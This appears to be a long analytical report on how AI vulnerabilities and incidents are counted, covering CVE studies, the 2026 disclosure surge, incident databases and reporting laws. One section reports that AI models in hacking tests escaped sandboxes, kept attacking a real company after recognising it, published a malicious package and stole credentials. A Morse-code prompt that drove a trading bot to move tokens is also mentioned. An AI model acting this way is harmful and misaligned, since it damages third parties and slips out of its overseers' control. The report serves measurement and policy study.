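Girnus and colleagues reduced the problem by running a keyword search before the language model. Suppose the search cut the 100,000 records to 5,000 and kept 450 of the 500 relevant ones. The same classifier would then flag about 428 records correctly and 46 wrongly. But it would never see the other 50 relevant records, and the 4,550 irrelevant ones would be harder to reject because they all contain AI-related words. If specificity fell to 90% on those records, the classifier would wrongly flag 455 of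 them, and about half the final list would be wrong. Girnus and colleagues say their process includes "confidence scoring" but give no error rates.

### The AISec 2025 study

*AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri et al., 2025) examines whether the CVE Program captures AI vulnerabilities adequately. Marcello Maugeri of the University of Catania and three colleagues sorted about 128,000 CVEs from 2021 to 2025 using several language-model agents in an actor-critic arrangement, where one agent proposes an answer and another criticises it. They presented their results in October 2025 at AISec, an academic workshop on AI and security.

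| Category | Share of CVEs | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary flaws in the AI supply chain | 1.05% | 1,340 |
| Adversarial AI | 0.52% | 670 |
| All AI-relevant | 1.57% | 2,010 |

Adversarial AI covers attacks aimed at the model itself, such as poisoning its training data. The agents also matched these records to NIST's 2025 taxonomy of such attacks. Some types of attack were underrepresented, and records with adversarial implications became more noticeable from 2024. Maugeri and colleagues conclude that current disclosure practices give a limited picture of attacks on models.

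The split lets readers choose a definition. Someone buying software to run models may want all 2,010 records, while someone studying model behaviour would start with the 670. Most published totals are not split this way.

The study's abstract gives no error rate for the classifier, which matters most for the 670 records. The agents placed only 0.52% of records in that category, so their false-alarm rate can't be much above 0.52%, which is lower than in the invented example. But at a false-alarm rate of 0.25%, about 320 of the 670 would be mistakes, and at 0.1%, about 130 would be. The critic may catch some errors, but language models that rated CVEs in an earlier experiment tended to get the same ones wrong, so agreement between two agents is weaker evidence than agreement between two people.

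Girnus and colleagues' yearly figures for 2021 to 2025 add up to 3.3% of all CVEs, about twice Maugeri and colleagues' 1.57%. Leaving out graphics hardware would reduce the 3.3% to between 1.4% and 1.8%, so hardware may explain most of the disagreement. Confirming this would require comparing the two sets of records, because two classifiers can flag the same number of CVEs but different ones.

### Kaspersky's tenfold rise

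In August 2026 the security company Kaspersky announced that recorded vulnerabilities in AI services had increased tenfold since the last quarter of 2025, to 935 in the second quarter of 2026 (*The number of vulnerabilities within AI services surged tenfold*, 2026). The announcement doesn't give the starting number, but a tenfold rise implies it was about 93.

That base is low compared with Girnus and colleagues' total for 2025, which averages about 530 a quarter, or 305 without graphics hardware. Measured from those averages, 935 would be a rise of less than twofold, or about threefold without graphics hardware. This comparison shows how much the multiple depends on a small starting number, though mixing two companies' counts is not a proper way to measure growth.

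It isn't clear exactly what Kaspersky counted. The announcement refers to "AI services", while the underlying report, Kaspersky's *Exploits and vulnerabilities in Q2 2026* (2026), refers in one place to language models, AI tools and similar plugins, and in another to products that "implement or use" AI. Under the broadest wording, a flaw in an accounting program's login page could count if the program had an AI assistant. Kaspersky takes its data from the CVE list, GitHub's security advisories and BDU, a Russian government database, so some of the 935 may have no CVE identifier. It also warns that figures for earlier periods may differ from those it published at the time.

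OpenClaw, an AI assistant that people run on their own computers, accounts for much of the rise, with more than 200 CVEs in the second quarter. If Kaspersky included them all in the 935, the other products had at most 735, or about eight times the implied base. The companies disagree even about the count for OpenClaw. Expel gave the number of OpenClaw CVEs it was tracking as 102 in one part of its article and 96 in another, and noted that more existed.

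The number of critical vulnerabilities grew more slowly than the total. Kaspersky counted 119, almost five times as many as at the end of 2025, which implies a base of about 25. Their share of the total therefore fell from roughly a quarter to an eighth. A fivefold rise is still large, and Kaspersky's quarterly totals had been growing since the start of 2025, so there is little reason to doubt that its database grew quickly. But to accept "tenfold" as a measurement, a reader would need the late-2025 count recalculated from the same sources and product list.

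### What a count must state

An analyst can make a total comparable by explaining in a few lines how it was counted. With invented numbers, the explanation might read, "We counted 900 CVE records published in 2025, as they stood on 31 January 2026, that affected any of 60 listed AI products, excluding graphics drivers. We counted each identifier once. Reviewers read 200 of the records and judged that 170 belonged in the count. Under the same rule, we counted 610 for 2024. The identifiers are in an attached file."

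From this, a reader can work out that about 765 of the 900 records probably belong, and that the 48% growth doesn't come from a change of rule. The publication date matters because the year in a CVE identifier can be earlier than the year the record appeared. The search date matters because databases add and revise records later. If the analyst used keywords or a language model, the statement should also include the keywords or the model and its instructions, along with an estimate of how many relevant records the method missed.

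None of the four vendors provides all this. Girnus and colleagues describe their method most fully, giving the date of their search (28 January 2026), the number of CVEs they searched and a warning that their categories overlap. Jordan's count is the smallest, but Jordan publishes the identifiers behind it, so a reader who disagrees about the WordPress plugin can take it out. If the other companies published theirs, an analyst could match the lists, find the records that only one company included, and recount all the records under a single rule.

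## Reading a rise in the number of vulnerabilities

A vulnerability count can rise sharply even when an analyst applies the same counting rule in both years, because people may search harder, assign identifiers to more of what they find, or have more software to search. In 2026, the yearly number of CVEs for all kinds of products more than doubled.

### The size of the 2026 rise

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concluded that AI was measurably changing the pace of discovery. The group counted 5,045 disclosures in January and 10,740 in August, according to Greig's *Google* (2026). *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), a monthly count of CVE Program records by the research organisation Epoch AI, gives 4,275 and 12,252 for the same months. The monthly number therefore doubled by Google's count and nearly tripled by Epoch AI's.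 Epoch AI counted 106,057 from January to November, two and a half times the 42,369 for the same months of 2025.

A narrower measure gave a larger multiple at first. Epoch AI (2026) counted only high- and critical-severity flaws from 21 large vendors and open-source projects, to avoid noisy submissions from less reputable sources. In June these organisations published more than 3.5 times as many as in their busiest month before April. A later version put the multiple at more than three and the June count at around 1,550. The June surge was concentrated at big vendors, since the 4,125 high- and critical-severity records across all CNAs that month were only 1.4 times the earlier record of 2,926, set in March. By October the figure for all CNAs had reached 8,492.

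The rise was also larger than forecast. In February, FIRST forecast a median of 59,427 CVEs for the year, with a 90% interval of 30,012 to 117,673, according to SecureWorld's *FIRST Forecast* (2026). By 5 December, Epoch AI's total was about 109,300, 84% above the median but still inside the interval. At November's pace, the total will pass the upper limit before Christmas.

About 20,300 CVEs were published from January to April, only 2% more than a third of the median yearly forecast of 59,427 (about 19,800). Measured against that median, nearly all of the overshoot came after April. An early claim that the forecast had failed used a lower baseline. In *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (2026), Jerry Gamblin, who works on FIRST's forecasts, calculated that publications in those four months were 46% above forecast, but used a yearly forecast of 43,757. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch*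 (2026) repeated the 46% figure.

### AI as the finder and AI as the product

Most of the new records concern ordinary software. The tenfold rise in Kaspersky's count of flaws in AI services was an increase of about 840 between the last quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026. Over the same period, Epoch AI's quarterly count for all products rose by about 7,600. Even on Kaspersky's broad definition of an AI flaw, AI products account for about a ninth of the rise, and probably less, because Kaspersky also draws on databases outside the CVE list.

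Much of the rise in vulnerabilities that Kaspersky reported came from OpenClaw, an AI assistant. OpenClaw had 495 CVEs in the first half of 2026, more than Oracle or Apple, according to gregkh, the account of Linux kernel developer Greg Kroah-Hartman.

Few vulnerability records name an AI tool as the finder. The security company VulnCheck identified 1,061 AI-found vulnerabilities in its review of the first half of 2026 (The Next Web, *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited*, 2026). That equals about 3% of the CVEs published in those six months, or 9% of the increase over the first half of 2025. Yet *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes Josh Bressers of VulnCheck as saying that AI-assisted searching drives "a majority of what we're seeing".

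Both statements can be true, because CVE records don't have to say which tool found a flaw. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives partners access to its Mythos model to search critical software for flaws. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that outsiders can measure only the findings Anthropic reports to open-source projects, not what partners such as Microsoft or Cisco find in their own products. Bressers's claim of a majority is therefore an expert's inference that nobody can check by adding up credited records.

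### Why more searching is the main cause

The rise still probably reflects more discovery rather than more flawed software. The number of CVEs published each month quadrupled between January and November, and developers can't plausibly have made software four times as flawed in ten months. *There's only so much code* (Dontje, 2026) reports that most of the new vulnerabilities are in old code from well-known products. Microsoft's monthly release averaged about 100 vulnerability advisories before June, then reached 975 in September and 1,415 in October. Microsoft had been assigning its own identifiers for years, so new CNAs can't explain that increase.

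Version 4.2.0 of the CVE rules can't explain the start of the surge either, because it took effect on 25 August, after the monthly count had nearly tripled.

The timing of the rise fits the arrival of better tools. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find vulnerabilities on its own, on 7 April, and OpenAI launched a similar programme for trusted partners in May. Epoch AI cautions that some of the spike may come from greater interest in finding bugs. That would still be a change in searching, but better models would explain less of the rise.

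Dontje expects the numbers to level off eventually, once developers have dealt with the backlog of old flaws and check new code with AI before releasing it. November's count was only 1% higher than October's, which might be an early sign of this. It might also mean that reviewers had reached their limit, in which case a growing number of unreviewed reports is missing from the count.

### Rival readings at the CVE forum

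At the CVE Program's forum in July 2026, Gamblin gave a talk called "The Vulnpocalypse is Cancelled". He argued that CVE is a system for naming flaws, so a longer list is no reason for panic. More organisations now assign CVE identifiers, and they record problems that would once have gone undocumented. He would rather measure exploitation and repairs than count CVEs.

He is right that a longer list of vulnerabilities need not mean more danger, but wider participation explains only part of the growth. His own analysis in May attributed almost all of the excess up to April to two organisations, which suggests that a few large publishers contributed more to the growth than many new ones did.

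Ben Edwards, Gamblin's colleague at Empirical Security, tried to measure the effect of AI by examining publication data for individual CNAs. He saw signs of recent growth but warned against relying on anecdotes. He also said that human review keeps CVEs from rising as fast as discoveries. The CVE Program's notes don't estimate how much of the growth came from AI.

The number of vulnerabilities a company reports finding with AI can be far higher than the number of CVEs attributed to it. Anthropic had listed 37,966 findings by early November, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), but VulnCheck could attribute only 442 CVEs to the company. Anthropic had marked 1,654 findings as duplicates and withdrawn another 419. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

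Some forum participants said the number of reports they received, including duplicates and false positives, had risen at least tenfold. Several noted that bad reports now look professional. A minority thought quality had improved, and a few had seen no meaningful change. The organisers treated the survey as a trial, so it is better evidence of the kinds of problems people face than of how common those problems are.

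Reports can also exaggerate severity. Erick Galinkin of NVIDIA told the forum that models tend to inflate scores when asked directly for a number. They may do better when they rate each CVSS attribute against its definition.

This makes changes in the mix of severities hard to interpret. In Epoch AI's data, the share of records rated high or critical rose from 41% in 2025 to 50% so far in 2026, and the share rated critical rose from 8.3% to 10.6%. But Trend Micro (2026) says that the critical share roughly halved as the number of CVEs grew. The two sources may cover different periods or use scores from different suppliers. Epoch AI uses the CNA's own score where there is one, so any inflated scores that CNAs accepted would raise its figures.

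### AI companies as CNAs

For an initial six months, the CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* would let leading AI companies assign identifiers to flaws they find in other suppliers' products. If the supplier is a CNA, the AI company must leave the assignment to it. Otherwise, the AI company must tell the supplier that it can use a CNA of its choice. If no other CNA has published a record after 72 hours, the AI company may publish its own.

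That would probably add many records for small open-source projects that have no CNA. Under the pilot, any publicly disclosed vulnerability that meets the CVE criteria should also get a record, however minor. VulnCheck found that Anthropic had made 7,349 of its findings public, about 6,900 more than the number of CVEs credited to it. If a third of that 6,900 qualified and received separate records, they would add about 2,300 CVEs, or 2% of the 2026 total so far, without any change in the software.

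Other terms would limit the count. The AI company must have people validate its findings and must check for duplicates. It should not assign an identifier if the attack works only in an unsupported installation or has no meaningful relevance to real-world security.

The pilot could also widen the difference between how AI companies record their own flaws and other suppliers'. OpenAI assigns identifiers only to important flaws in its own products, but if it joined the pilot, it would be expected to record even minor public flaws in other suppliers' software. This would add flaws found by AI companies to the list without adding any flaws in their models.

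### Splitting a rise into its causes

An analyst with the individual records from two years can remove one cause of a rise at a time. In an invented example, the count rises from 1,000 to 2,500.

| Step | Cause | Extra records | Can public data separate it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recount both years under one set of rules | Changed rules | 300 | Partly |
| Set aside CNAs that joined between the two years | More organisations assigning identifiers | 200 | Mostly |
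| Set aside products released between the two years | More products | 400 | Partly |
| In the remaining products, compare flaws in code that already existed in the first year | More searching | 550 | Partly, mainly for open-source software |
| Compare flaws in newly written code | More weakness per product, or more searching of new code | 50 | No |

The recount has to account for vendors' policies as well as the CVE Program's rules. The Linux kernel team became a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) in February 2024 and began assigning identifiers to thousands of bug fixes. According to jericho.blog (2026), the team knows that not all of these bugs are vulnerabilities, but reasons that "any bug could be a security bug". An analyst could remove the records that an ordinary CNA would have declined to issue, but would have to judge each fix.

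Every CVE record identifies the CNA that assigned it, so separating the records of new CNAs from those of existing ones is the easiest step. Excluding the new CNAs' records can remove too much, though, because another CNA might have recorded some of the same flaws if the new one had not joined. The analyst can check how many records the products a new CNA covers had before it joined.

New products are harder to separate from existing ones because suppliers name them inconsistently. Aubrey Olandt of Red Hat told the forum that incomplete identifiers make it difficult to match flaws to products. An analyst can fix the names and release dates by hand for a small set of AI products.

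To tell whether a rise reflects more searching or a weaker product, an analyst needs to know when each flaw was introduced. If the flaw was already in last year's version, last year's count missed it, and finding it now doesn't mean the product has become weaker. Open-source projects keep a history of changes that usually shows when a flaw was introduced, but closed products don't offer outsiders such a history. A retrained model has no dated lines of code to which an analyst could trace a flaw.

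A rise in the number of flaws found in new code could reflect worse programming or more thorough searching. To tell which, testers could run the same tool, with the same budget, on last year's release and this year's. If it found 12 flaws in the old release and 15 in the new one, the difference could easily be chance. If it found 120 and 150 in releases of similar size, that would be some evidence that the new one was weaker.

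The order of the steps also matters. The extra Linux records came from both a new CNA and an unusually broad policy, so they could go in either of the first two rows. The analyst should therefore state the order and count each record only once.

Nobody seems to have published a complete breakdown of the 2026 rise by cause. Epoch AI's group of 21 organisations partly controls for new CNAs, because it consists of established vendors and projects. The group's data and Dontje's evidence about old code together support searching as the main cause. They can't show whether new code has also become less secure, for example because developers now write so much of it with AI.

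### The case that exposure rose too

Attackers exploited more vulnerabilities in 2026, but the increase was much smaller than the rise in disclosures. VulnCheck's count of exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of the year was 10% higher than in the previous six months, while published CVEs rose by 45%. Dontje gives increases of 37% and 105%, respectively, over a year. Google counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities from January to August, compared with 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate rose by about two-thirds.

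Of the 1,061 AI-found vulnerabilities that VulnCheck identified, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%. The Next Web puts the rate for all vulnerabilities at 1.4% and describes the two rates as roughly the same. The 1.4% appears to be VulnCheck's 495 exploited vulnerabilities divided by the roughly 34,900 CVEs published in the same six months, but some of the 495 were probably published in earlier years. Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks exploitation, deliberately does not divide these two counts, partly because the number of CVEs also grows when more organisations can issue identifiers.

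A fairer comparison is with VulnCheck's figures for 2025. Attackers exploited 422 of the more than 40,000 vulnerabilities published that year, or about 1%, according to CyberScoop. Because only 14 AI-found flaws are known to have been exploited, their underlying rate could be between about 0.8% and 2.2%, so the data don't show a clear difference. That count may also grow, because evidence of exploitation often appears long after disclosure and the main bug-hunting models came out only in April and May.

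Attackers seem to be getting faster, even if AI-found flaws are no more attractive to them than other flaws. The median time from publication to known exploitation, as measured by VulnCheck, fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. Part of that fall could reflect the large number of new CVEs rather than faster attackers, because attackers have more recent flaws to choose from.

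Google's figures also suggest that disclosed flaws have become more useful to attackers. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before the vendor knows about it. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that zero-days rose from an average of eight a month in 2025 to 11 a month in January to August 2026, while exploited vulnerabilities of all kinds rose from 10.5 to 18. The difference is the number that attackers first used after disclosure, which rose from about 2.5 a month to seven. Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to work out what patches repair.

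A count of exploited vulnerabilities can understate an increase in attacks, because it includes each vulnerability only once, no matter how many groups exploit it. For example, six groups of attackers exploited CVE-2026-1731, a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software that an AI research agent found. Google saw one group exploiting it within four days of its disclosure, and the other five followed within the week.

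Whether finding an old flaw makes users safer depends on how many of them install the fix. Suppose 100,000 people use a router with a flaw that nobody knows about, and there is a 1% chance that attackers will discover it this year and successfully attack everyone. The expected number of victims is 1,000. A researcher then finds the flaw, the vendor publishes a patch, and 90% of users install it before any attack. If the patch gives attackers a 50% chance of working out an exploit and successfully attacking the remaining 10,000, the expected number of victims rises to 5,000. If 99% install the patch, it falls to 500. The break-even point is 98%, and CVE records don't show what share of users install a patch.

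## AI incident counts and their use in policy

A vulnerability database records what attackers could do, while an incident database records harm that has happened or nearly happened. An incident need not involve a vulnerability, even though counting incidents sounds much closer to measuring exposure. For example, if a scammer clones a woman's voice and persuades her mother to send money, the voice generator may have worked exactly as its maker intended. One vulnerability can also cause a thousand incidents or none, so neither count can be converted into the other.

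*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) sorted the 148 incidents that the AI Incident Database added from May to July 2026. The largest groups were scams and impersonation, with 27, and political influence operations, with 25. Only 11 involved AI agents, cybersecurity or operational misuse, where one would expect most of the exploited weaknesses to be. In one of these 11, someone reportedly used a prompt in Morse code to make a trading bot transfer $200,000 in tokens.

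As of July 2025, there was still no agreed definition of an AI incident, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

### The AI Incident Database

Sean McGregor, a machine learning researcher, began work on the AI Incident Database in 2018. He took the idea from aviation, where investigators archive accidents so that airlines don't repeat them. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, and human editors decide how to handle it. Reports about the same event share one incident number, and people usually count incidents, not reports.

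*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) gives editors five questions: whether there is a specific event, whether they can identify an AI system, whether the system helped cause the harm, whether there was real harm or a credible near miss, and whether the evidence is adequate. For the third question, editors consider whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI.

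The database counts an event as a near miss only if something outside the system prevented the harm. If a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, that is a near miss, but if the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down, it usually isn't. This distinction is reasonable, but it means the database can't show how often built-in safeguards prevent harm.

Weaknesses that nobody has exploited go into a separate category called issues. In the AI Incident Database's example, an altered street sign that fools image-recognition software is an issue, and it becomes an incident when it fools a car on a road. Similarly, a researcher who demonstrates the invoice trick on her own test account has found an issue.

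Editors can also list a repeat of a known incident as a "variant" under the first one, which lowers the total. But they can record both a whole campaign and a single episode within it if each is useful to readers, which raises the total.

The highest incident number on an AI Incident Database page about Anthropic is 1680. Editors retire numbers when they merge duplicates, so the number of separate incidents up to that point may be slightly lower.

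### The OECD's monitor

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), which draws its entries from news articles rather than from submissions. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the groups that mention AI into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. Another model compares each new entry with the ten most similar existing ones to determine whether they belong together.

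The OECD defines an incident as an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm to people, property, communities, the environment, critical infrastructure or legal rights. It defines a hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to such harm.

| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | One event or connected episode | One group of news articles |
| Who sorts the material | Human editors | Language models |
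| What counts | Harm and near misses | Harm, and events that could plausibly lead to it |
| Latest total | About 1,680 | About 19,533 |

The second total comes from the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, with entries up to 1 December 2026. It is nearly 12 times the first, but it combines incidents and hazards. Of the first 17 entries on the page, all dated 1 December, six were hazards. One was a former OpenAI researcher's warning that AI could destroy the value of property and gold. Another was a plan by Nvidia and SpaceX to put a data centre in orbit. The total also includes a hazard listed in September, the news that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to slow down AI development.

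### What moves the totals

Both collections depend on journalists. The OECD notes that AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. Some of the growth in its total therefore comes from growth in AI news generally. The share doesn't measure safety either, because it would also fall if newspapers wrote more about AI companies' stock prices.

Atherton and McGregor expect the database to overrepresent English-language reporting, wealthy countries, prominent companies and spectacular events. In early 2026 Atherton tried to correct this by searching news sources in the Balkans and south-eastern Europe for incidents the database had missed. He later looked closely at Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people, and at least 15 of the 148 incidents added from May to July concern that country. Atherton warns readers not to conclude from this cluster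 that Kosovo has a severe AI problem, because it reflects where he looked. One researcher caused a similar spike in symlink flaws in 2008.

Editors can also add an incident long after it happened. The same batch includes a wrongful arrest from 2021, and only about a third of its first 122 incidents are dated between May and July 2026. The count of 148 therefore measures how many incidents the editors added over those three months, not how much harm occurred in them.

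Duplicates are a bigger problem for the OECD's monitor. It adds articles to an entry for only four days, and the OECD says that later articles are likely to become separate events. Matching can fail even within a single day. On 1 December, the monitor listed an AI-assisted attack on Canadian government networks as one entry, then combined Canadian breaches with an unrelated British test on a simulated network in another.

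The total can even fall. A listing with entries up to 14 September showed a total of about 17,629, while one from the OECD with entries up to 16 September showed about 17,048. The most likely explanation is that the OECD removed or merged some entries. It also changed its whole sorting method in November 2024 and has been relabelling older entries since. Analysts comparing 2023 with 2025 need to know whether the relabelling was complete when they downloaded the data.

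Neither total accounts for how much people use AI. Suppose a billion uses of chatbots lead to 100 recorded incidents in one year, and three billion lead to 200 the next. Incidents have doubled, but the rate has fallen by a third, from 100 per billion uses to about 67, and a newspaper could truthfully report either change. This calculation is routine in aviation. The AI Incident Database cites an 81-fold fall in aviation deaths since 1970, adjusted for the miles passengers fly. There is no equivalent record of AI use, and it would have to combine uses as different as a query about a recipe and an agent's access to a bank account.

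### Two Copilot flaws in the incident collections

The gap in Copilot's audit log never received a CVE identifier, but both incident collections include it. The AI Incident Database lists it as Incident 1218, and the only report there is the account Pistachio published.

The OECD monitor's entry, *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files*, labels the flaw an incident even though, in the entry's words, "no specific harm event is described as having occurred". By the OECD's own definition, that sounds more like a hazard. Under the AI Incident Database's current editors' guide, which is newer than the entry, many editors would file it as an issue rather than an incident.

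The gap in Copilot's logs was arguably an incident. Korman first noticed it by accident, so Copilot had probably left false records in other companies' logs without any attacker. A company that relied on its log had already been harmed, even if no employee stole a file. An editor who accepted this argument would count one incident, though thousands of companies might have had incomplete logs.

SearchLeak, the Copilot flaw that did get a CVE identifier, shows a different kind of error. The OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* labels it an incident on the grounds that attackers had exploited the flaw before Microsoft patched it. But the entry's summary reports only that attackers could have stolen data and that the security firm Varonis discovered the flaw. The language model may have mistaken the researchers' demonstration for a real attack.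 An analyst who added CVEs and incidents would count SearchLeak twice, once as a flaw and once as harm that may never have occurred.

### Models that entered real systems during tests

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a sealed test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic, Meta and Google later confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

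Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to review records of 141,006 past test runs, which is how it found its cases. In these tests, Claude had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. The instructions said there was no internet access, but Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had mistakenly left the connection open.

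In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name matched that of the fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. It recognised that the company was real but continued. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company, whose credentials Claude then stole. In the last run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

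Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed anything. Without the review, these breaches might never have entered any database. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in transcripts that the review's first search had missed.

The news site The Information first reported Meta's case, and Meta confirmed it (Fortune, 2026). Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes Meta's and Anthropic's breaches to configuration errors, whereas OpenAI's agent had used a previously unknown vulnerability to reach the internet. Willison (2026) noted on his blog that Google had confirmed that Gemini hacked three companies.

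The AI Incident Database gave Anthropic's first disclosure three incident numbers, one for each organisation. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1627* (2026) has 16 reports attached and covers four test runs as a single incident. Another database could reasonably count one announcement, six runs or 15 infected systems. The OECD's monitor combined all three breaches in one entry, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). That entry is dated 1 September, a month after the disclosure, so it may be a second entry that follow-up articles produced.

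The monitor has two entries dated 6 August for what appears to be a single case involving Meta. According to the OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026), no damage occurred. The OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) says the model altered another company's internal systems, which it treats as harm to property. Someone counting entries would get two incidents, and would have to decide which entry to believe before counting the harmful ones.

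The dates are unreliable too. Anthropic's cases go back to April, but it didn't say when each one happened, so the AI Incident Database dates Incident 1627 to the day of the disclosure. The database dates the January incident to September, probably for the same reason. A monthly chart would show a burst of AI break-ins in late summer that actually reflects an increase in the number of companies checking their records.

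Vulnerability counts would miss most of this. The table applies the CVE Program's rules to the parts of these incidents.

| What went wrong | Would it get a CVE identifier? |
|---|---|
| The test environment had internet access by mistake | Probably not, because it was a configuration error in particular installations |
| Breached companies had weak passwords or exposed pages | Probably not, for the same reason |
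| One company's application allowed SQL injection | Possibly, but many flaws in a company's own website never get one |
| Claude uploaded a malicious package | No, because general-purpose malicious code is not a vulnerability |
| Claude kept attacking after recognising a real target | Probably not, because no attacker exploited a flaw in Claude |
| OpenAI's models used an unknown flaw to get out | Yes, if the flaw was in a product that a CNA covers |

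Even in the last case, the record would list the software that failed to contain the model, so a search for OpenAI's products would not find the record.

Anthropic's review includes a denominator, which incident data almost never have. Six bad runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. This rate is a minimum, since the search missed some transcripts, and it applies only to hacking tests on models without their usual safeguards, not to customers' use of Claude. Another laboratory could calculate the same rate for its own tests, and the two rates would be far easier to compare than two lists of incidents.

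### How the counts reach policymakers

The most widely quoted annual counts of AI incidents come from Stanford University's AI Index. According to Globaia, which keeps its own list of AI failures, the 2026 edition gives 362 incidents for 2025, compared with fewer than 100 a year until 2022. Stanford takes the numbers from the AI Incident Database, according to Our World in Data (2026), which republishes them.

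Between May and July 2026, editors added at least 35 incidents dated 2025, raising that year's total by about a tenth from the 362 published in the Index. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that totals for past years keep changing. The most recent year in any edition is the least complete, so recent growth looks smaller than it will later. One way around this is to compare first-published figures, which count each year after a similar delay. The Index's 2025 edition gave 233 incidents for 2024, so the rise to 362 is 55%. This comparison doesn't correct for the effects of wider searching and more news coverage.

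Several other charts also draw on the AI Incident Database. An MIT tracker uses a language model to classify the database's reports by severity and cause, and Globaia's list is partly based on them. If all these charts rise together, that is largely the same evidence repeated.

Incident counts also reach the public through the press. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that reported AI incidents rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the 2024 total. Booth cautions that greater media coverage explains some of the rise, but people who quote the percentage in speeches tend to leave this out.

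The guide McGregor wrote with Atherton tells researchers not to present incident counts as comparative safety rates without a defensible measure of exposure. It adds that a lack of records for a sector or country isn't evidence that no incidents occurred there. Policymakers would do better to follow this advice than McGregor's less careful description of the database, in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026), as "the world's standard measure of AI harms in the real world".

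Growth in incidents has also served as an argument for new rules. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, opens by saying that AI incidents have been "occurring with growing frequency" and points out that the United States has no concerted effort to collect them. The case for collecting incidents doesn't really need the claim about growth, because if nobody collects the data systematically, a government has good reason to start whether harm is rising or falling.

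### Legal duties to report

Mandatory reports could eventually give governments better data than news articles do, but the current laws cover only a narrow range of events.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. They have to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law lists four kinds of incident:

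- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, actually causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- outside a test designed to provoke it, a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

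Anthropic's testing breaches injured nobody, so they probably fell below these thresholds. Even the theft of a model's weights doesn't qualify under the first item unless somebody gets hurt.

The reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary with anonymous, combined figures. With thresholds this high, the first summary could easily contain a very small number or a zero. A zero would mean that no developer reported a critical safety incident. It would not show how often prompt injection, theft of customer data or break-ins like those of 2026 occurred.

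The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident more broadly, as one that directly or indirectly leads to a death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Since August 2025, providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". It isn't obvious whether the theft of credentials from one company would count as serious harm to property.

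Under the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk systems, such as hiring software or medical devices, will have to report incidents to national authorities. They will usually have 15 days after learning of an incident, but only ten for a death and two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. High-risk systems include many of the AI products that affect people most directly. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the July 2026 amendment postponed the Act's duties for these systems to 2 December 2027 for some and 2 August 2028 for others. The Act requires authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information, and it doesn't require them to publish individual reports.

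When these reporting duties begin, official totals will jump. Suppose a country has 200 serious incidents every year and journalists find 20 of them. If a new law makes companies report 100, the published total rises fivefold while the number of people harmed stays the same. A critic could cite the jump as evidence that AI had become more dangerous, or that the law had failed. Statisticians can limit this confusion by publishing the news-based and mandatory series separately for the first few years.

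### American proposals for an AI vulnerability database

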